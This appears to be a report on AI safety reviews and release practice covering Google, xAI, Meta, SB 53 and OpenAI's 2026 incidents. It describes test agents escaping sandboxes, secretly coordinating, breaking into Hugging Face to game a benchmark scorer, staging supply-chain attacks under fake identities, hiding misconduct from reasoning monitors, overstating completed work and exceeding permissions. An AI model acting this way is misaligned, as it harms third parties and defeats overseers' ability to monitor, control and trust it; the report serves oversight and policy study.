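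A late model card matters much less if the tests were done on time. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suspected that they weren't. In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he said the delay could mean either that Google hadn't finished testing or that it had a new policy of withholding results until full release.

The wording of Google's documents is consistent with the first explanation. A Google spokesperson said that "development evaluations and assurance evaluations" had taken place before release. The May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) uses these terms for routine tests of whether a model follows content rules. An internal council used the assurance results in its release decisions. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, are done separately under the Frontier Safety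 Framework. Google wrote that its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. By that reasoning, it could have released 2.5 before finishing the new tests without breaking its own rules.

The reasoning depends on progress being fairly smooth. If a model stays under Google's alert threshold, the company assumes that nothing it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking but stayed below the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and quicker work on protections. The alert worked as intended, but if the result came in after 25 March, the model was already public.

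Google told TIME that it gave the model to the UK's AI Security Institute only after release. The institute could still report a problem, but Google would then have had to withdraw or change a product already in use.

Google's practice has improved since. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in November 2025, the month it released the model, along with a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Prompt reports matter more as releases speed up. Shao (2026) counted four models in Google's small, cheap Flash line within 106 days, and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed 3.7 Flash by three weeks. A card for 3.7 Flash that took 22 days would have appeared after 3.8 Flash was released.

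### Grok 4 without a card

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card (Nolan 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, argued that this was worse than what Google and OpenAI had done, because they at least tested their models before release and wrote down the results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Without a published report, neither man could prove his point. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

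On 8 July, the day before Grok 4 came out, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and praised Hitler. In late June Musk had complained that the chatbot was too "woke", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it, according to eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4*. The new instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI later blamed the posts on a different set of instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people. Willison (2025) relays a reply from another developer, Ian Bicking, who argued that other companies' models can't be pushed that far by changing a few lines of instructions, so xAI must have been looser about safety in the model itself.

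Around the start of 2026, X users used Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in little or no clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly. X restricted the feature to paying customers and then, in mid-January, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. CNN reported in January that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the previous weeks. It also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on Grok. The three may not have left over a disagreement, but losing senior people leaves a small team less time to check new features.

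Publishing a system card promptly would probably not have prevented either scandal. The first came from a change to Grok's instructions and the second from an image feature, and neither required a new model. The strictest tests in system cards also concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. xAI's delay in publishing the Grok 4 card is better evidence of how much the company valued review than of what caused the scandals.

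### Meta's automated decisions

Before 2025, human specialists had to check new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks in several stages of review, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. The US Federal Trade Commission has supervised Meta's handling of personal data since 2012, and staff said this was why the company had to review products for privacy.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) described internal documents showing that software would take over up to 90% of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements. Human review would no longer happen by default. Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people,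 and violent or false content.

Automation would let product teams ship updates without waiting for a reviewer. Former employees objected that engineers aren't privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. One warned that self-assessments had become box-ticking in the past. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used people for "novel and complex issues". Rob Sherman, a Meta privacy executive, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that staff had written down recurring decisions in advance, such as rules for deleting data, so that a system could apply them without anyone having to remember them.

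Sherman's argument is a good one for routine questions. Software doesn't get tired or forget a rule. DORA recommended much the same approach for software teams, so that reviewers could concentrate on the few risky changes. If Meta's old reviews resembled the approval boards that reject almost nothing, the company also had little to lose by automating them. The problem is that the product team answers the questions that determine how much review it gets.

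Whether the new system catches more problems than the old one depends on how many of the seriously flawed features the questionnaire sends to people. Suppose, in this invented example, that Meta reviews 1,000 features, 100 of which have a serious problem, and that hurried human reviewers catch 50 of those problems. Meta then sends 900 features to software, which catches 30% of the serious problems in them. People review the other 100 features with ten times as long for each, and catch 80%. If the questionnaire sends 70 of the seriously flawed features to people, the new system catches 56 + 9 = 65 problems. If it sends 40, the new system catches 32 + 18 = 50, the same as before, and if it sends fewer than 40, the new system catches fewer problems than the old one.

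All of that gain comes from giving the human reviewers more time. If Meta instead cut their number until they were as hurried as before and again caught only 50% of the seriously flawed features they reviewed, the questionnaire would have to send every such feature to a person just to match the old result. In October 2025 Meta did cut jobs in its risk organisation. According to an internal memo reported by Business Insider, automated reviews had reduced the need for staff in some roles. Meta maintains that the automated process is more consistent and accurate. It could show this by having people review a random sample of the features that software approved and publishing how many problems they found.

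In 2025, Meta thought it could manage with far fewer human reviews, but it kept them in the European Union because the law there is stricter.

### Laws that tie the report to the release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, largely prevents developers from publishing reports after release, as Google did. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an older one. A system card counts as such a report. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

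SB 53 also defines its terms, so a company can't avoid the law's requirements just by relabeling a model. A company deploys a model when it makes it available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would have a weak case for calling an experimental release development when it was giving the model to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later training, though a small model could still fall below that threshold.

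Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. They may not make materially misleading statements about compliance. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, so bad publicity and legal discovery probably deter more than the fine does.

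The EU's AI Act relies more on regulators than on publicity. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and keep technical documentation for the European Commission. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the Commission a safety report on each model by the time it goes on the European market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of the most capable models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company could be fined far more in Europe than in California.

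Other American states have followed California. New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to IAPP, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares both with a law in Illinois. These laws weaken the competitive argument for releasing first and reporting later, since rivals who sell to the same customers have to publish too.

Enforcement has been limited. The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

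OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods. It said this model couldn't, according to its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release instead of in the model's safety report. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. In its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, California makes a broader accusation about the company's culture.

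### Better review or better paperwork

A publication deadline can improve a safety review by forcing the company to finish it. A developer that must summarise its risk assessment on launch day can't easily put off the assessment until after release, and making up results would break the law. Publication also lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct. The Midas Project could object to GPT-5.3-Codex only because OpenAI had published both its safety framework and the model's risk rating.

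SB 53 sets no minimum for the tests. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the law's floor low because a company basically has to adopt a plan of its own choosing, be honest about it and follow it. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. A company may also change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened it, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) notes that it lacks the outside audits in an earlier bill.

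The duty to publish could make a hurried review slightly worse. If the launch date doesn't move, the testers, who understand the results best, may have to help write the report in the same week they are finishing their tests. Companies can reduce this problem by drafting most of the report early, but that also makes an awkward result from the last tests less welcome.

Events since January 2026 suggest that SB 53 has improved safety reports more than the reviews behind them. The law was in force when SecureBio got four business days with GPT-6 Astra, and when OpenAI released the August update despite the worse self-harm result. Google had started publishing Gemini reports promptly in November 2025, before the law took effect, so even the improvement in reporting may owe as much to the earlier criticism as to the law. In the formula *c* × *b* × *f*, a report does little directly to increase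 the share of problems that testers find, but it can raise *b* a little, because executives know that outsiders will read about any finding they ignored.

How much it raises *b* depends on what outsiders can learn from the report. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that a reader should be able to trace a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the protections, and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets only a summary of the company's judgment. A card could make these steps much easier to follow by giving the date of each test, what the testers had no time to do, and who accepted the remaining risk.

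The safety law also does not cover most harm from products. It defines catastrophic risks as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, so Grok's images and ChatGPT's flattery fall outside it. It requires little public information about models before release, though large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state in August 2026 to go further and require monitoring while companies train and test their models. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the change might be needed but would also burden smaller competitors.

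Meta's European exception suggests that a law changes review more when it governs how a company makes decisions than when it governs what the company publishes. California has begun to move in that direction. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that the state must be able to check what companies tell it, which will require stronger outside assessment. In September 2026 the governor signed two bills creating a framework for independent AI audits and a register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An auditor with dated test records could establish whether a company finished its dangerous-capability tests before releasing a model, which outsiders still can't do for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

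## OpenAI in 2026: warnings about test monitoring before the Hugging Face breach

In OpenAI's most serious accident of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of the company's test environment in July during tests of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring tests of its newest models properly. California's SB 53 requires a safety report when a company deploys a model, but that requirement would never have applied to the model mainly responsible for the accident, because it was never meant for release.

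### The employees' emails

The warnings became public on 29 September 2026 in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by The New York Times, whose reporters had seen the emails. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures. They also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had brushed these aside or acted on them too slowly.

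OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told The New York Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". The article contains no denial that the exchange took place.

The executives answered the employees' warnings and gave the release schedule as their reason for pressing on. This makes the emails unusually good evidence of release pressure. In the GPT-4o case, by contrast, staff complained about a launch date that leaders had set. The article doesn't specify exactly when the employees wrote, which tests they meant or what monitoring they wanted.

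OpenAI's firing of three safety employees in the autumn may also discourage such warnings. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its information rules. Two of the three had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

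### What OpenAI noticed before the breach

OpenAI had other warnings besides the emails. Most of the dates below come from the company's own review, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 26 August. The information about the 27 June alert comes from OpenAI's longer technical report, which Sabin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

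| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents in a shared software store | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One team noticed this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Used the store as a message board while moving through the network | Received an alert and decided that the test need not stop |
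| 4–8 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | Didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research system | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

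Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

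OpenAI had given the agents a benchmark of 898 hacking problems. Its models had never solved 198 of them, some of which may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. According to METR and Redwood, the agents had quickly found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. The attack didn't help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had reached its answer.

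People at OpenAI therefore noticed part of the problem more than a month before the breach, and the failures came afterwards. OpenAI has not publicly explained why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. They may have been used to models cheating, since OpenAI calls its work against such cheating "a constant effort". If so, this would be a small case of what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

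In July staff did act, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board or grasp why it mattered. They removed the access that agents had gained and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages. The agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilt store was ready. Staff had a finding and acted on it, but the fix didn't remove the danger, so *f* in the formula *c* × *b* × *f* was close to zero.

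### Why the test was more dangerous than the product

OpenAI removes a model's refusals for capability tests, but in July the agents also lacked most of the protections around its public products, including the usual standing instructions, filters, and an automatic reviewer that checks a model's actions. OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests.

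The test itself was dangerous. OpenAI gave a model with strong hacking skills very difficult problems and a huge amount of computing power, then removed many of the safeguards against misbehavior. The test harmed a company that had no part in it, whereas an ordinary product test puts only the testers at risk, if anyone.

OpenAI later measured the effect of the missing protections. In similar tests, ChatGPT's standard instructions and set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that the production safeguards it had at the time "would have prevented" the incident. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford University, had said in Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) that the breakout happened only because the company had intentionally switched off its guardrails.

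OpenAI's safety framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so its rules required little protection for the agents it was testing in July.

Removing a model's refusals makes sense when a company wants to measure what the model can do, but that reasoning doesn't apply to monitoring. A monitor that stops an agent when it leaves the test environment affects only runs that have already gone wrong, so OpenAI could have removed the refusals and still monitored the model.

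Monitoring takes computing power and staff time, so it can delay a launch. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitoring would delay a release by two days, and that skipping it carries a 10% chance of an escape that halts work for two weeks. Skipping it would then delay work by 1.4 days on average, so an executive who counts only days would skip it. The calculation leaves out the damage to Hugging Face, which doesn't appear in OpenAI's schedule.

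### Whether monitoring would have prevented the breach

The emails show that staff gave a warning and executives declined to slow the tests, but not that the measures the employees wanted would have stopped the breach. The best evidence that those measures would have worked is OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring system it was using in August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

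That estimate is probably too favourable. OpenAI says that during its investigation it used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted after studying an attack will do well on that attack, so the system the employees could have obtained in the spring would have been weaker, by an unknown amount.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June. If the monitors had paged the same people two weeks later, those people might have made the same decision. They might also have seen much clearer evidence, since the agents' written reasoning explicitly mentioned attacking another company's systems.

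Another escape on 20 September tested the improved system. An agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, got round its network restrictions and sent about 20 queries to a public chatbot. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that the monitor raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it within three minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

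NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI's safety case for that run assumed that the agent couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The agent did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the steps OpenAI took after the July attack had been insufficient.

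Staff took two and a half hours to stop the agents in September, but the same delay in July would still have left them enough time, because they would have had more than a day's notice. So the requested monitoring would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had been nearly as good as the August version and if the people on call had been willing to end the test, though the second condition is more doubtful. Monitoring would not have stopped the agents from getting out. Outside researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

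The link to release pressure is also less direct than the emails suggest. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that no model it planned to release soon was involved and that the main model involved was a research prototype. A launch date for the prototype therefore could not have rushed its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, had a smaller role. It repeated one of the attacks and copied some private data into a public dataset.

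Release pressure could still have left the tests unmonitored. OpenAI uses its hacking tests to decide what safeguards its products need, so slower testing would delay later launches. If the company had kept monitors off its tests to save time, the research prototype would have gone unmonitored too. But someone may have failed to extend the monitors to a new kind of work. OpenAI says it "did not extend" its safeguards to all internal tests, but does not say why.

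The outside investigation didn't establish whether the release schedule played a part, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. They didn't review the emails, the signs in May or the decision of 27 June. A record of who decided which tests to monitor, and when, would show whether it did.

### Escapes at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during testing. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found three such cases by the end of July. Anthropic said it had left internet access on by mistake. Meta also blamed a misconfigured test. Irregular, the firm testing Meta's model, said the case involved neither an escape from a sealed environment nor a sophisticated attack, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise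 security problem*.

These cases suggest that risky testing is common across the industry, though no public evidence shows that executives at the other companies had rejected a warning. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no products to launch, also recorded 19 actions by models that exceeded the limits of its tests. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it found no resulting harm. Tests can therefore go wrong without release pressure, although that pressure can give a company a reason not to watch them closely.

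### Whether release is still the right place for a check

METR argued for earlier checks in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), 18 months before the breach. Companies test cars and toys before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer, but METR compared powerful AI to research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strong precautions long before anyone uses the results. Testing a model just before release does not prevent a thief from stealing it earlier, an employee from misusing it, or the model from acting against its developer's wishes during training. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities at least before wide internal use, monitor that use and tell the public more about unreleased models.

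*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) likewise treated internal deployment as a key source of risk. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), it also affects later public releases, because companies use their strongest unreleased systems to build the next ones. The paper warns that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is blurred enough for some working internal systems to escape the rules altogether. The Hugging Face breach happened during research.

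After the breach, Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, put the argument more strongly in a post that Axios quoted: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He expected a capable model with bad aims to do damage during training or internal tests.

Hobbhahn's claim fits the July breach but is too strong as a general rule, because many dangers depend on how many people can use a model. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon usually can't get it from a model that only OpenAI's staff can use. METR itself called testing before release "likely a necessary measure", though not a sufficient one, and didn't want companies to stop it.

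The safeguards that OpenAI says would have prevented the breach are ones it built for its public products. If it hadn't needed to protect those products, it might have had far fewer safeguards to extend to its internal tests. A company that moved safety staff from release checks to internal checks could therefore weaken both.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, written a few weeks before the breach, warns that delaying a release can backfire. If a company keeps using a model internally to build a stronger one, any flaw in the first model's aims may carry over before the public sees either. Meanwhile, outsiders fall further behind what the company can do and have less chance to discover the dangers. The post accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but recommends against it unless the company also slows development and internal use.

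The July breach supports the post's claim that serious harm can start inside a company, but it doesn't show that faster release would help. OpenAI later ran simulated tests with bait targets and without production safeguards, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests. A hurried release would leave less time to build the safeguards that keep such behaviour from reaching customers.

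An internal check would face release pressure too, because a company needs its test results before it can launch. It might be easier to skip than a release check, because outsiders don't know when an internal test begins and no one expects a published report on it. The simplest protection is a rule that a test can't start unless the monitors are running and someone on call has the authority to stop it. OpenAI adopted part of such a rule in August by requiring monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If OpenAI keeps the rule, employees won't have to persuade executives to pay for monitoring each time a launch is near.

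## OpenAI in 2026: the GPT-6 Astra release and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Within ten weeks of admitting that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it had behaved badly in internal tests. Both decisions slowed the company down, which makes them rare public examples of a binding review stage at an AI developer.

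### The pause before Astra

On 6 August 2026, while still developing Astra, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability. Its safety framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to its post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rules called for isolated test environments, limited network access, stronger encryption of the model and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release.

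OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its explanations of the slowdown don't quite match. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

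The second explanation fits the dates better. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had halted risky work in its research clusters immediately after the incident. At a security conference days before the company announced its finding about Astra, its employees were already describing a slowdown. So an accident probably started the slowdown, and the review of Astra prolonged it. The review is the better sign of a working process, because OpenAI acted on a test result before Astra had harmed anybody. A company can't count on an accident to prompt caution before each launch.

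The safeguards took computing power and time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, five weeks of that work would therefore take six. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in outside testing on a set of long hacking scenarios, Astra succeeded on average 59% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist misuse. On a set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

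OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group that included the US government.

Outside testers seem to have gotten little of the extra time. SecureBio had four business days with Astra. Apollo Research had three days, but it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read on only two of them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI spent most of the delay on safeguards, which was probably the right priority after July, but a delay of several weeks could have left room for more outside testing as well.

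### Two tests with opposite results

OpenAI argued that Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol as well as better protected. The most striking evidence came from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that OpenAI's agents had been working on in July. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and hid a second copy of each answer in services surrounding the test, which the model had no permission to attack. Breaking into these services took about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems, so a model was unlikely to do so by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs (56% in OpenAI's earlier announcement). Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

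The UK AI Security Institute tested for similar misconduct in a different setting. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had an AI model write 100 scenarios. In most of them, the tested model took over a hacking challenge partway through, with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. The instructions named certain local networks as in scope and didn't mention the internet, which seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated every computer and person the tested model dealt with, so it could do no real harm.

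A *supply-chain attack* reaches a target by corrupting software it uses. In a typical bad run, Astra found that part of the target's system came from an open-source project, wrote malicious code, opened an account under a false identity and submitted the code to the project's maintainer for approval. It sometimes sent harmless contributions first. In some runs, it posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

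| | OpenAI's test | The UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits target | Services planted around the test | Open-source projects on a simulated internet |
| What counts as the worst result | A substantial attack on those services | An attempt to deliver malicious code to a project |
| GPT-5.5 | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29% |

Both groups switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The two models ranked in the opposite order in the institute's test, so a harsher test alone doesn't explain the difference.

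Astra may have learned to avoid the offence that had just embarrassed OpenAI without learning the general rule behind it. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match its own test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Astra's other results are consistent with a narrower lesson, because the improvement was smaller in some less familiar situations. In a test of whether models respect warnings and access errors, the share of runs in which the model looked for a way round fell from 64% to 19%. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34. Astra still did things such as taking a password from a running service and using it without asking.

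Ability probably also explains part of the reversal. To complete a supply-chain attack, a model had to get past the checks that keep automated programs from opening accounts, and many runs ended there when the model ran out of turns. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6% may therefore partly reflect failed attempts rather than restraint, and Souly and colleagues call their figures a lower bound for this reason. Attacking the services in OpenAI's test took fewer steps.

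The institute's own main worry is *simulation awareness*, meaning that a model may act differently because it has noticed that its surroundings are fake. Astra noticed some of the mistakes made by the AI models simulating the computers. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nobody was there, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But the institute pointed out that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated. A model that will attack anything it believes to be fake is safe only if it never makes that mistake.

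The same doubt weakens OpenAI's reassuring results. Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being in a test in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying its tests had not established that Astra would behave reliably in other settings.

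In the institute's tests, the model's behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the task. Souly and colleagues added one line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, then reran the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing. Unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A clear instruction therefore prevents most of the attacks, although few customers will think to write one.

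Second, Astra often asked for permission. In the same ten scenarios, it asked at least once in 82% of runs, while the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to continue using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. If a person had been replying, many of these attacks might have stopped when Astra asked. Asking gives much less protection on long, unsupervised tasks, which companies increasingly give to agents.

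### What OpenAI knew when it released Astra

UK AISI published its full findings on 28 September, but OpenAI had early results at launch and included them in the system card. In those early tests, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. The institute then made its simulation more realistic and reported the 29% figure. The 12% and 29% figures may not measure quite the same behaviour, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's early warning was too mild.

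OpenAI therefore released a model that an outside institute had seen attack other people's software. It could defend the decision because the institute had tested Astra without its filters and thought the filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. OpenAI also began monitoring customers' use with the kind of system it had built for its own staff. Adding safeguards around a model instead of changing the model itself is a legitimate response to a finding, provided the safeguards work.

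Monitoring is the weak point, because OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to reveal misconduct there. Astra could also escape detection when OpenAI's testers told it to do badly on purpose. OpenAI wrote that if later models continued the trend, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It said it released Astra anyway because the model had a better record of respecting restrictions.

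The case for release therefore relies on the alignment tests, which Apollo thought inconclusive and the institute's simulation partly contradicted. The review clearly constrained Astra's release over the risk of hacking by malicious users, since OpenAI delayed the launch, strengthened refusals and restricted access. It also constrained the release to some extent over the model's own conduct, but the standard the model had to meet was less clear.

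### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and could have announced it at its developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September. The day before, the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had cancelled the release, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026).

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at completing demanding tasks on its own, but it did worse on tests of alignment (how well a model does what people want). Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών για την ασφάλεια* (2026), a Greek account of the Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, lists two faults. The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without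 asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. Jain said in a statement reported by The Irish Times that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

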